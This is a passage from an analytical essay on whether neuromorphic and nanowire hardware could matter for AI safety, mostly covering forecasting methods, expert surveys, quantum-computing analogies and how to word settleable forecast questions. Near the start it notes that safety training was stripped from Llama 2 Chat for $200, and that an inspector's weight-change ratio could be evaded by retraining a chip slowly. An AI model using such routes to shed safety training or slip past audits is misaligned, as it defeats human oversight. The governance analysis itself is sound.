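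Small changes can be enough to cause trouble. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports that researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. For chips that keep learning, Kashif and colleagues propose logging

weight-change ratio = weights changed since the last sample ÷ total weights

If 1.2 million of a Loihi 2's 120 million synapses changed, the ratio of changed synapses to total synapses would be 1%. An inspector who saw a sudden jump in this ratio would have reason to look more closely, but the jump wouldn't show what the chip had learned, and somebody could avoid it by retraining the chip slowly. Nanowire junctions have no circuit to report that they have changed.

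Self-assembly had the strongest experimental support in 2023, because researchers could make a network by drying a drop of wires. Rager and Webster imagined kits for researchers and later for hobbyists, much as molecular biology tools spread beyond the best-equipped laboratories. They compared the risk to 3D-printed weapons. If anyone could make the hardware, treaty inspectors would have no short list of factories to monitor.

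But the drop of wires is only one part of a computer. The network sits on a chip with electrodes, and Rager and Webster's list of unsolved problems begins with how to add more working inputs and outputs. Their preferred training method also needs a conventional computer. They accepted that production would stay in specialised laboratories if it required lithography or electron microscopes. Kashif and colleagues describe today's neuromorphic supply chain as small and costly, so cheap production of a useful device is as hypothetical now as it was in 2023.

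### Is it worth working on this now?

Safety research takes years, and it is better to have the results before a dangerous technology is common. Even a small chance that the hardware will matter could therefore justify a small effort. Suppose *p* is the probability that it matters, *q* is the probability that early work does something nobody would otherwise have done in time, and *V* is how valuable that would be compared with spending the same effort on the safety of today's AI. Early work is worthwhile if

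*p* × *q* × *V* > 1

With invented values of 5% for *p* and 20% for *q*, *V* has to be above 100, which is a lot to ask of any research. The first two or three people in an empty field might achieve that, but the fiftieth almost certainly wouldn't. The field was close to empty when Rager and Webster wrote. They found only one paragraph on misaligned AI in a 97-page review of neuromorphic computing.

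They listed opportunity cost as a counterargument themselves, and replied that the rate of progress on self-reorganising networks was highly uncertain and that they would welcome a cost-benefit assessment. They wanted funders to pay people who already build the hardware to work on its safety, so that few safety researchers would have to leave urgent work on existing AI, though the money would still have other uses.

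A bigger problem with the plan is that the same research could speed up the hardware. Rager and Webster hoped that studying how large networks of junctions behave would help people interpret them. But they also said that controlling those junctions was the main bottleneck to using nanowires for AI. A researcher who learned to interpret the networks might well learn to control the junctions too. The hardware would then arrive sooner, and its other dangers would remain.

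Waiting has some appeal, especially if AGI could do the research faster later. Scher and colleagues argue against relying on early AGI to solve alignment, because it might not be capable or trustworthy enough. Those are good reasons to worry about aligning a superintelligence, but they apply less strongly to working out how to audit a memristor chip, a much smaller problem where people could check many of the answers by experiment.

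However, AGI would speed up development of the hardware as well as research on its safety, so it might not give safety researchers any extra time before the hardware arrives. It would also do little to speed up treaty negotiations. This makes early technical work on nanowires hard to justify, but favours some low-effort legal preparation.

 

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* recommends that governments regularly revisit which computing technologies they control. They could then define an AI chip by its performance, such as how fast it runs a standard model at a given quality, instead of by the memory attached to it. A few people could draft that definition in months. It would be useful even if neuromorphic chips never arrive, because GPU makers may replace high-bandwidth memory too.

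## Which forecasting methods suit a technology this young?

The case for early safety work depends on *p*, the probability that neuromorphic hardware will matter, and the 5% used above is invented. Forecasters have several methods for estimating *p* better. Researchers have checked some of these methods against real outcomes, but mostly for technologies with long records and many buyers.

### Extending a trend

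The simplest method assumes that a technology will keep improving as it has so far. In a generalised form of Moore's law, cost falls by a steady percentage every year. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, ties cost to experience instead:

*c* = *B* × *x*<sup>−*w*</sup>

On the experience curve, a unit costs *Bx*<sup>−*w*</sup>, where *x* is the number of units ever made, *B* is the cost of the first one, and *w* sets how quickly the cost falls. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2<sup>−*w*</sup>, so with *w* = 0.32, for example, every doubling cuts it by about 20%.

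Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such laws on 62 technologies, including transistors and beer. They fitted each law to the data before a given past date, then compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A law combining the two fitted past data well but predicted so badly that they dropped it.

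The two best methods, Moore's law and Wright's law, performed alike because production usually grows exponentially, and when it does, they give almost the same forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' errors usually have the same sign and a similar size. A forecaster who gets the same answer from both therefore shouldn't be much more confident than with one.

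Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a fixed trend plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If *K* is the standard deviation of the shocks, *m* the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and *t* the number of years ahead, the expected squared error is

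*K*² × (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*t* + *t*²/*m*)

The *t* comes from future shocks. The *t*²/*m* comes from estimating the trend with limited data, a mistake that grows with every year of the forecast. Leaving out the fraction for now, a ten-year forecast from 5 yearly changes gives 10 + 100/5 = 30, and one from 30 changes gives 10 + 100/30 ≈ 13.3. The standard error from the short record is then √(30/13.3), or 1.5 times as large. With the fraction, it is about twice as large. (Five changes need six yearly data points, and 30 need 31.)

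For transistors *K* was 0.24, and for DRAM it was 0.38. With a value of 0.3, and again leaving out the fraction, one standard error corresponds to these factors:

| Years ahead | From 5 yearly changes | From 30 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 1.55 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 3.0 |

Including the fraction raises the 5.2 to about 10. A technology forecast to improve tenfold over a decade could then easily improve a hundredfold or not at all. Across their 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found squared errors about twice as large as this formula predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. After they corrected for this, the predicted errors matched the real ones well.

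They also showed how to estimate the chance that one technology will overtake another. Take the earlier example of a 30-fold gap and a required margin of 3, where neuromorphic chips double in performance every year and their rival improves by 40%. The catch-up formula gave 12.6 years. Suppose the neuromorphic trend came from 5 yearly changes with a *K* of 0.3, and the rival's from 30 changes with a *K* of 0.24. After ten years, the expected shortfall is 0.93 on a logarithmic scale and its standard error is 1.86, so the chance that neuromorphic chips are already far enough ahead is

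Φ(−0.93 ÷ 1.86) ≈ 31%

A single date of 12.6 years hides that chance completely.

### Too few chips and too few sales

Nobody has five comparable yearly changes for neuromorphic hardware. Intel has made two generations of Loihi, which gives one change. IBM's TrueNorth and NorthPole give another, but NorthPole isn't a spiking chip. Farmer and Lafond's formula works only if *m*, the number of yearly changes, is above 3. Nagy and colleagues accepted a technology only if it had at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data, measured in a unit whose meaning stayed the same.

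The lack of a stable unit may be the worst problem. Between TrueNorth and Loihi 2, neurons per chip stayed about the same and synapses per chip fell by more than half, yet the largest machines kept growing because engineers connected more chips. A forecaster could use these figures to draw a rising, flat or falling trend. (Farmer and Lafond had a milder version of this problem with televisions, which improved so much that the price of "a television" stopped meaning the same thing.)

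Low production also makes Wright's law hard to use. Suppose the 1,152 chips in Hala Point were all the relevant manufacturing experience. Making a million more would take nearly ten doublings of cumulative production, which would cut the cost per chip by 89% if each doubling cut it by 20%, or by 64% if each cut it by 10%. But Jon Peddie Research estimates that 3 to 8 million neuromorphic chips shipped in 2025, mostly for small devices. If manufacturers gained the same experience from making those, another million chips would be less than half a doubling and would cut the cost by under 10%.

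*The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, also found that projected costs changed materially with assumptions about how far experience carries over between designs and regions, even at the same learning rate. Those assumptions are particularly hard to make for neuromorphic hardware because a digital spiking chip benefits from everything chipmakers have learned about ordinary transistors, while a nanowire network benefits from very little of it.

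Using Wright's law to predict a date also requires a sales forecast. Data centres will buy neuromorphic chips in volume only if the chips are competitive, which is what we are trying to forecast.

Farmer and Lafond's error estimates also reflect a selection effect. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs weren't clearly falling, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive, so the estimates apply to technologies known to be improving. These methods therefore suit conventional accelerators, which have a long record of falling costs, much better than neuromorphic chips. They can supply the accelerators' growth rate for the catch-up formula, but the growth rate of neuromorphic chips has to come from elsewhere.

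### Asking experts

When data are too scarce, forecasters usually ask experts on the technology. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng et al., 2021) tested this approach on six energy technologies. The researchers compared experts' past forecasts with forecasts from Wright's and Moore's laws, and checked both against actual costs in 2019, up to ten years later.

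The models' ranges contained the real cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. Experts also tended to give narrower ranges for future costs, which suggests they were overconfident.

Both methods underestimated progress in five of the six cases, but that is not enough reason to move experts' dates for neuromorphic hardware earlier, because experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of American nuclear costs that were too low by a factor of about three for several decades, and Gartner and HP both expected new computing hardware too soon. Meng and colleagues think widespread policies and market forces helped energy costs fall faster than expected, and neuromorphic chips have had no comparable push.

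The test could include only technologies for which the models had data. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, reports that the researchers warned against concluding that models do better than experts in most cases. They also noted that experts are often the only source for emerging technologies. Neuromorphic hardware is roughly in that position, so the questions forecasters ask experts matter a good deal.

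Forecasters can ask experts about the technology and use past data to forecast its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method for doing this that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. Experts rate how complex a design is and how much customisation it needs, and forecasters then look up how quickly costs fell for similar technologies. In tests on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83 to 100% of actual costs. Experts could probably rate Loihi, HERMES and a nanowire network in the same way. However, the method only estimates how much costs fall with each doubling of cumulative production, so forecasters would still have to predict when those doublings will happen.

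Quantum computing is a closer comparison. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1, and a large enough machine could break RSA-2048, a common form of encryption. Mosca and Piani, in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, asked 26 experts when a quantum computer would be able to do this. On average, they put the probability at 28 to 49% within ten years and 51 to 70% within 15. The ranges are wide because the experts chose from broad bands, one of which covers 30 to 70%.

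A year earlier, the ten-year estimate had been 14 to 34%. PostQuantum's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026), a critique with the same title as the survey, argues that it is hard to tell a change of opinion from noise with so few people and such wide bands. This seems slightly too harsh. The upper estimate rose by 15 points, but if three of the 26 people had raised their answers by 40 points each, the average would have risen by less than 5. Still, the panel had shrunk from 32 people, so some of the rise may come from a change in who replied.

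The critique's better point is that the survey's numbers were already out of date when readers saw them, because several papers published in the weeks after the survey closed sharply reduced the hardware needed to break encryption. A survey about neuromorphic hardware and AGI would probably go out of date just as fast.

### Comparing devices before anyone sells them

Engineers can compare new devices on paper long before any products exist. Around 2010, the American Nanoelectronics Research Initiative was funding many possible replacements for the ordinary transistor, some based on electron spin and others on quantum tunnelling. Their inventors described them differently, which made them hard to rank.

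In *Overview of Beyond-CMOS Devices and A Uniform Methodology for Their Benchmarking*, Nikonov and Young (2013) collected details of beyond-CMOS devices from their inventors and calculated how each device would perform in the same circuits. They started with the area, delay and energy of one switch, used those to estimate a simple logic gate, and built up to a 32-bit adder. Estimating whole circuits can reveal problems that a test of one device misses. A switch may use almost no energy and still make a poor adder if it needs long wires or extra parts to pass its signal on.

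The ranking depends on which circuit the engineers choose. *Beyond-CMOS Device Benchmarking for Boolean and Non-Boolean Logic Applications* (2017) extended the method to neural-network circuits, where spin-based devices compared better with ordinary transistors than they had on conventional logic.

This method fits neuromorphic hardware well because it doesn't need a sales record. In an invented example, a crossbar with 256 rows and 256 columns has 65,536 cells that each use 1 femtojoule per multiplication, or about 66 picojoules in total. The chip also has to convert 256 column currents into digital numbers, which adds 512 picojoules if each conversion takes 2 picojoules. The whole circuit then uses nearly nine times as much energy as the cells alone. The same exercise would be a good check on Rager and Webster's nanowire estimate, which leaves out the electronics around the network.

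The method can't predict when a device will be manufactured. The benchmarks only estimated how well a device would work if somebody managed to build it, so the fact that none of the candidates has replaced ordinary transistors in processors doesn't show they were wrong. They are most useful for ruling out devices. If a complete circuit would perform worse than a GPU even on optimistic assumptions, its manufacturing date hardly matters.

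### Two models from quantum computing

People who forecast quantum computing have the same basic difficulty as people who forecast neuromorphic hardware, since both technologies are young and face a strong rival. Choi, Moses and Thompson (2023), in *The Quantum Tortoise and the Classical Hare*, ask when a slow machine with a better algorithm overtakes a fast one. If a problem of size *n* takes *f*(*n*) steps on an ordinary computer and *g*(*n*) on a quantum one, and the ordinary computer does *C* steps in the time the quantum one takes for a single step, they break even at the size *n*\* where

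*f*(*n*\*) = *C* × *g*(*n*\*)

To search an unsorted list of *n* items, an ordinary computer needs about *n* steps and a quantum computer about √*n*. Choi and colleagues estimate that the ordinary computer runs each step about a million times faster. If this ratio is *C*, the quantum computer finishes first only on lists longer than *n*\* = *C*², or about a trillion items. If *C* were 10,000, the threshold would drop to 100 million. A 100-fold error in *C* therefore changes the threshold 10,000-fold.

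The quantum computer also has to be big enough for the problem. For a trillion items, Choi and colleagues estimate about 40 logical qubits, which are qubits protected from errors. Each takes about 1,000 physical qubits, so the machine needs about 40,000 physical qubits, which they expected IBM to reach in 2026 or 2027. But the paper gives a slower trend too, with 100,000 physical qubits by 2033 and 100 million by 2049. Working back from those figures, IBM would reach 40,000 around 2031, so two reasonable extrapolations of the same company's progress differ by about four years.

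A GPU can run any algorithm that a spiking neuromorphic chip can, so *f* and *g* in the equation usually have the same shape and *n* cancels out. The spiking chip is then better at every size or at none. A crossover requires an algorithm whose work grows more slowly with *n* on the spiking chip than on the GPU. Suppose that only √*n* of a model's *n* units are active at a time, in places too irregular for a GPU to skip the rest. If each active unit takes 1,000 times the resources on the spiking chip that an average unit takes on the GPU, the two break even at a million units, and the spiking chip is better above that. Whether useful large models can work this way is an open question.

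Storage capacity and loading time also matter. Hala Point could store only about an eighth of a trillion-weight model. A quantum computer loses its advantage in a search if it has to read the whole list first, unless it searches the same list many times. Similarly, a memristor chip that is slow to write would suit a model that stays the same for months better than one that keeps learning.

Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, extrapolated the hardware itself. They combined the number of physical qubits, *N*, and the error rate of operations, *p*, into an estimate of how many logical qubits a machine could support:

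*N* ÷ [4 × log(√10 × *p*/10<sup>−18</sup>) ÷ log(0.01/*p*) + 1]²

A logical qubit takes about 4,000 physical qubits if one operation in 1,000 fails, and 900 if one in 10,000 does. By one estimate, breaking RSA-2048 would need about 4,100 logical qubits, which means 16 million physical qubits at the higher error rate.

They then fitted an exponential trend to the record-setting machines for each measure and repeated the calculation on 1,000 random resamplings of the data. The median date for breaking RSA-2048 was 2050, with less than a 5% chance before 2039. They considered this estimate optimistic, partly because it assumes one machine can hold both records. When they tested the model on earlier years, one of ten results fell outside its 90% range, as expected from a well-calibrated model. But these tests looked only a few years ahead, and using only data since 2014 gave much earlier dates.

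Estimates of the required hardware have since fallen. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) cut the estimate for breaking RSA-2048, previously 20 million physical qubits, at least 20-fold. In October 2026 the company Alice & Bob proposed a design that would take three days using 22,593 "cat qubits", which are built to resist one kind of error (Ivezic, 2026, *Alice & Bob*). If the number of qubits grows at the slower of the two rates above, about 54% a year, a 20-fold cut brings the date forward by seven years. Sevilla and Riedel's model couldn't account for this because it fixed the requirement at 4,100 logical qubits.

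Sevilla and Riedel's other forecast shows how much definitions matter. They gave less than a 5% chance that anyone would demonstrate basic fault tolerance before 2026. According to PostQuantum, by 2025 Google's Willow chip had preserved an error-corrected qubit for more than twice as long as its best physical qubit lasted. Many people would call that a demonstration, but Willow has only about 100 physical qubits, far too few for one logical qubit on Sevilla and Riedel's index.

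Forecasters could build a similar index for analog chips from the number of weights and the precision of the cells. Designers already trade one kind of performance for another. HERMES, for example, has a fast mode and a precise mode. But there are too few chips to show a trend, and better algorithms would have a different effect than in quantum computing. A way to break RSA-2048 with fewer resources helps only the quantum computer, while an algorithm that lets a small model do a large one's work would make neuromorphic chips more useful but would usually help GPUs just as much.

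### Multiplying many steps

Another approach is to list everything that has to happen, estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones, and multiply. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, did this for AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They used ten steps:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for AGI | 60% |
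| AI that learns faster than people | 40% |
| Running cost below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Enough chips and power | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by depressions | 95% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply ten probabilities to get 0.4%, and they admit that any framework that does this is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, and ten at 90% give 35%, so a forecaster who is a little too pessimistic about every step ends up far too pessimistic about the whole.

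The steps also have common causes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI research speeds up enough to make each of ten steps 95% likely, and that otherwise each is 50% likely. Each step on its own then has a probability of 72.5%, and multiplying ten of those gives 4%. The correct answer is

0.5 × 0.95<sup>10</sup> + 0.5 × 0.5<sup>10</sup> ≈ 30%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they avoided this trap, for instance by assuming that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster. Avoiding it consistently is hard, because by the seventh step the forecaster has to imagine a world in which six unlikely things have already happened. The steps can also obscure a single doubtful assumption. The 16% figure, for example, depends on an estimate that the brain performs 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, roughly a million times the rate implied by the lifetime estimate of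 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations mentioned earlier.

Breaking an argument into a chain of required steps can make either side of the debate about neuromorphic hardware look weak. The hardware's development looks hopeless when it is split into a working cell, a reliable process, a factory, a compiler, a large customer and a few more steps. But the objection to studying it also depends on a chain of four premises. If each premise were 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole objection would have only a 41% chance of holding.

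Chains also leave out alternative routes. If digital, analog and nanowire hardware each had an independent 10% chance of becoming competitive in time, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. The real figure would be lower, because a very early AGI would arrive before any of the three was competitive. Chains are still a good way to find out which step people disagree about, as long as nobody relies too heavily on the final probability.

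### Can anyone predict when a new technology will arrive?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, argues that people almost never get the timing of a new technology right until it is about two years away, and often not even then. People foresaw aeroplanes and nuclear weapons but didn't predict that they would arrive in 1903 and 1945. He says some people were still claiming two years beforehand that each would take another 50 years.

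In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec extended the trend in computing power and predicted that supercomputers would perform 10 trillion operations a second by about 2010, which he thought would be enough to match a human brain. Computers reached that speed in time, but human-level AI didn't arrive. Its arrival also depended on how fast people would learn to build AI and how much computing power they would need at a given level of knowledge, and nobody could graph either one. It is similarly hard to forecast when neuromorphic hardware will become competitive, because the date depends on device physics, software and the progress of GPUs.

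The record of neuromorphic forecasts mostly supports Yudkowsky. Gartner's five-year forecast and HP's three-year forecast were wrong, and Furber's five-year forecast is hard to call a success.

However, some predictions made years ahead have been right. The industry experts correctly predicted about five years ahead that 5-nanometre chips would keep familiar transistors and wiring. In 1961 President Kennedy promised a Moon landing before the end of the decade, and NASA achieved it in 1969. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts extended up to 20 years ahead, with errors of about the expected size. Sudden jumps in established trends also seem uncommon. Sevilla and Riedel cite a study of 37 technological trends that put the base rate of large discontinuities at 0.1% a year for each trend, or about 1% in a decade.

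These forecasts all succeeded where much was already known. The chip experts knew how long each stage of development takes, so they could predict that something would not happen. NASA had a huge budget and needed no new physics. Farmer and Lafond forecast the costs of products that already existed. Yudkowsky's objection is about predicting when a technology will first arrive, and it is much harder to answer in that case, though famous surprises are also easier to remember than inventions that arrived on schedule.

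The objection is a stronger argument against confident dates than against forecasting itself. Yudkowsky accepts that someone without a sharper model should spread probability over many outcomes. Even a forecast that looks only two years ahead can be useful here. Given how long even Jalapeño needs after tape-out, such a forecast nearly settles premise 2 for anyone who expects AGI in 2027 or 2028.

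It doesn't help someone who expects AGI in 2040, or who wants to know when researchers will learn to control nanowire junctions. For a discovery like that, the best available method may be to guess a yearly chance *h* and calculate the probability that it happens within *t* years:

1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*t*</sup>

If *h* is 1%, the probability over ten years is about 10%, and if *h* is 5%, it is about 40%. The record of nanowire research so far doesn't clearly favour either value.

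## What would a usable forecast have to contain?

A usable forecast needs an agreed definition of success, because a yearly chance of 1% or 5% means little without one. If the forecast were "Neuromorphic chips will rival GPUs by 2030", people could still argue in 2030 about whether it had come true. A supporter could cite something like the Peking University chip, which Chik reported as up to 478 times faster than an Nvidia GPU, and a sceptic would reply that the GPU was two generations old and the task was solving one kind of equation.

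Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommends checking that a clairvoyant who read the question could say definitively whether the event happened, a test it credits to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat that would have failed this test. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear who had won, because the bet didn't clearly define "restaurant" or "regularly sell", and an arbiter had to decide.

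### A claim that can be settled

A claim about neuromorphic hardware has to fix the hardware family, the workload, the quality of the answers, the machine it competes with, the measure, the deadline and the judge. The vague claim fixes only the deadline. One way to rewrite it is:

> By 31 December 2030, will a published independent test show a neuromorphic system using less energy per output token than the most efficient conventional accelerator on general sale at the time? Each system runs a language model with at least 10 billion parameters, and the neuromorphic system's model scores no more than one percentage point below the conventional system's on a named set of benchmarks. Every prompt has 4,000 tokens and every answer has 500. Each user receives at least 30 tokens a second. A meter at the wall measures the power of the whole system. "Neuromorphic" covers hardware that computes with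 spikes or does most of its arithmetic inside the memory cells that hold the weights, plus IBM's NorthPole and its successors. MLPerf's published results settle the question. If MLPerf runs no suitable test, three referees, named when the question opens, decide from other published measurements.

The definition of the hardware probably matters most. *Neuromorphic Computing's Two-Market Problem*, a commercial market study, lists published estimates of the 2024 market from $28.5 million to $6.1 billion, largely because they cover different things. The definition needs to name NorthPole because a general rule that covered it, such as "keeps all its weights on the chip", would also cover some conventional accelerators. Groq and Cerebras build chips that rely on large amounts of on-chip SRAM, and hardly anyone calls those neuromorphic.

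New designs that are hard to classify will keep appearing. The start-up Extropic's Z1 chip, for example, runs transistors at such low power that they behave randomly, and computes with averages of the results. The approach descends from Boltzmann machines, an early kind of neural network. Whether Z1 counts under the wording above is debatable, so the question should come with a list of examples classified in advance.

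Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) claims energy savings of more than 100-fold over GPUs for language-style models, but the company also plans to split the work between Z1 and conventional accelerators. If Z1 took over the part of the work that used 80% of the energy (an invented share) and cut that energy 100-fold, the whole system's energy use would fall only 4.8-fold. The forecast question therefore measures the energy the whole system draws at the wall.

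The energy per token in IBM's results depends heavily on where power is measured. Flickner, Arthur and colleagues (2024) ran a 3-billion-parameter model on 16 NorthPole cards at 28,356 tokens a second. The cards drew 672 watts, or 24 millijoules per token, but the server that holds them also has to power processors, memory and fans. In IBM's later test of an 8-billion-parameter model, six such servers drew 10 kilowatts, or about 1.7 kilowatts each. If the server in the earlier test drew the same power, it would have used 59 millijoules per token, about two and a half times the figure for the cards alone.

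Run time can't substitute for metered energy. Karfakis and colleagues found that A100 runs with durations within 10% of each other differed by up to 6.6 times in energy per GPU. Modelled figures shouldn't count either. *Neuromorphic Diffusion Language Models* (2026), for example, estimates energy per token by counting operations and memory transfers in the model's linear layers and multiplying each by an assumed energy cost. This is a sensible way to compare designs, but a buyer can't use it to determine how much power the finished machine will draw.

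A usable forecast has to specify the lengths of the prompt and the answer, because they can determine which chip uses less energy. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran a small Llama model on an Nvidia H200, with 16 requests at a time and a context of about 4,000 tokens. It used 7.46 joules per output token with 10-token answers and 0.72 with 512-token answers. The GPU has to read the prompt once in either case, and a long answer spreads that energy over more tokens. Their totals imply roughly 1,100 joules to start each batch and 0.59 joules for each output token after that. A rival chip that used a flat 2 joules per output token would therefore use less energy than the H200 for the 10-token answers but more for the 512-token answers.

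The minimum speed per user may be the most contentious condition. Flickner and colleagues reported that NorthPole produced 72.7 times as many tokens per joule as a GPU, but they compared it with GPUs running at their lowest latency, where GPUs are least efficient. A minimum of 300 tokens a second would favour NorthPole, which gives each user about 357. A minimum of 30 would let the GPU use large batches, which take less energy per token. Voice assistants need speed and overnight coding jobs don't, so it would be reasonable to ask the question once with each minimum.

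Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, so in practice the judge has to rely on a benchmark that somebody already publishes. But the relevant competitors may not enter it. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* gives the example of a forecast about superhuman play at the video game Angry Birds. So few people were working on the yearly competition that the answer depended on whether anyone competent would enter. A neuromorphic company might likewise stay out of MLPerf because the test is expensive or because it expects to lose. The referees are meant to handle that case, and forecasters should also give a separate probability that anyone enters.

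### Milestones on the way

Forecasters can't use the outcome of a question that resolves in 2030 to correct their views in 2027. They need a sequence of earlier events to predict, in which the outcome of each event is evidence about the next.

| Milestone | Nearest result by December 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-billion-parameter language model at equal quality and lower energy per token | NorthPole ran an 8-billion-parameter model at equal quality, with no GPU comparison | no |
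| A win over a current accelerator in an independent benchmark | comparisons by the teams that built or programmed the systems | no |
| A large cloud deployment | a NorthPole prototype rack connected to IBM's cloud service | no |
| A frontier model trained on the hardware | SpikingBrain, whose developers trained it on GPUs | no |

IBM is closest to the first milestone. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* reports that the compressed Granite model averaged 56.8 across 19 benchmarks on NorthPole, against 56.4 for the original. Reaching that score took up to two weeks of extra training on eight H100s. The parameter count is within reach, because IBM has also worked out how to spread a 20-billion-parameter model over 104 cards and a 120-billion-parameter one over 440, though it gives no measurements for either.

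Energy is the harder part. One copy of Granite used 84 cards and 10 kilowatts to generate 10,341 tokens a second for 28 users, or about 0.97 joules per token. When IBM doubled the context to 4,096 tokens, the cards had room for only 14 users and output fell to 5,098 tokens a second. If the power stayed the same, each token took nearly 2 joules.

As a rough guide to the competition, OpenAI's Jalapeño used about 55 millijoules per token on a trillion-parameter model, with eight prompt tokens for every answer token. NorthPole's published speeds imply about 220 millijoules for the same mix, on a model with less than a hundredth as many parameters. The comparison is unfair to NorthPole in one respect, because its figure includes servers and fans while Jalapeño's uses only the chips' rated power. Jalapeño also isn't on general sale, so it couldn't be the official baseline. Even so, a fair test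 alone seems unlikely to put NorthPole ahead.

The third milestone needs a numerical threshold for "large". Manifold's *AI chip to 1 GW in 100 days before 2032?*, a question on a play-money prediction market, is a good example of careful wording. It concerns how quickly a new chip series can go from first working silicon to one gigawatt of installed capacity, and it defines a series by its vendor, microarchitecture and base die. (Its 50% probability means little, since hardly anyone had traded.) But a threshold in gigawatts would penalise efficient chips. A better threshold for neuromorphic hardware would be enough capacity to replace 10,000 H100s on a named workload for paying customers.

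IBM's recent purchases are evidence against such a deployment. IBM (2026) announced in August that, under a $240 million agreement with Together AI, it would install a large cluster of Nvidia B300 systems in its cloud to run open-source models. If NorthPole had been ready to compete for that work, IBM would have been an obvious first customer. This is only modest evidence against the chip, however, because Together AI presumably wanted hardware that runs almost any model.

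The fourth milestone matters for the claim that neuromorphic hardware could help create AGI instead of running it afterwards. The hardware could be competitive at inference without reaching this milestone. *SpikingBrain explained* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that even the SpikingBrain project still relies on GPUs for training.

How much should a miss change a forecast? Say a forecaster gives the hardware a 15% chance of being competitive by 2035. She thinks that hardware on course for this would pass the first milestone by 2029 with probability 80%, and that hardware not on course would pass with probability 20%. If 2029 ends without a pass, her 15% should fall to

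0.15 × 0.2 ÷ (0.15 × 0.2 + 0.85 × 0.8) ≈ 4%

and a pass should raise it to about 41%. (All three inputs are invented.) A miss because nobody ran the test should move her much less, which is another reason to record whether anyone entered.

Nanowire networks are so far from these milestones that we would learn nothing from a miss. Rager and Webster worried about long-term memory inside a network, among other developments, so an earlier question could be whether anyone will publish a network that still performs a trained task after 30 days without retraining. A yes would be a reason to revise the yearly chance of controlling the junctions, years before anybody could test a language model on such a network.

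### What forecasting platforms have asked

At least one platform has asked about neuromorphic chips directly. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Which of the following companies will announce a new neuromorphic chip* (2022) covered Intel, IBM, BrainChip and Qualcomm, with a deadline of 30 June 2023. Much of the wording is good because it specifies the source, each company's own newsroom, and gives examples. A new system like Pohoiki Springs would count, but not a new use of an existing chip.

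The question resolved as yes for Intel because of Kapoho Point, a compact system made from the Loihi 2 chips that Intel had announced in 2021. The Intel document that settled it dates from 2022, yet when the question closed in July 2023, the 66 forecasters still gave Intel a 19% chance. Most of them seem either to have missed the announcement or to have doubted that a small system built from existing chips would qualify. In any case, the question was about announcements, and Intel could have announced a new system every year without getting any closer to matching a GPU.

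Manifold's *Will different hardware be used for training and for inference of neural-networks?* is much looser. It stood at 95%, and resolves as yes if its author judges that common practice by 2030 involves "significantly" different hardware for the two jobs. One listed example of a yes is running inference on hardware designed mainly for inference. Conventional chips like Jalapeño could meet that condition, so the high probability is not evidence about neuromorphic hardware.

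None of these questions is about whether the hardware will be competitive before AGI. *Mantic Monday*, a column about prediction markets, lists important questions that markets mostly neglect, and observes that some are long-range, some are conditional and some are hard to resolve. A question about neuromorphic hardware and AGI is all three, which may explain its absence.

### Two distributions instead of two dates

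Once "competitive" and "AGI" each have a definition, a forecaster can spread probability over periods for both. Every number in this illustration is invented, though the AGI column leans towards the earlier of the published forecasts:

| Period | AGI arrives | Hardware becomes competitive | Chance of AGI then and hardware first |
|---|---|---|---|
| by 2030 | 45% | 3% | 45% × 1.5% = 0.68% |
| 2031–35 | 25% | 12% | 25% × 9% = 2.25% |
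| 2036–45 | 15% | 30% | 15% × 30% = 4.50% |
| later or never | 15% | 55% | 15% × 45% = 6.75% |
| **total** | 100% | 100% | **about 14%** |

The calculation assumes that the two dates are independent. If AGI arrives in 2031–35, the hardware is first if it was ready by 2030 or if it becomes ready in 2031–35 but before AGI. The chance of the first is 3%. The hardware has a 12% chance of becoming ready in 2031–35, and the table includes half of that, for a total of 9%. The same method applies to the first and third periods. The last row leaves out cases where both dates fall in "later or never", because that category includes worlds where the hardware never arrives.

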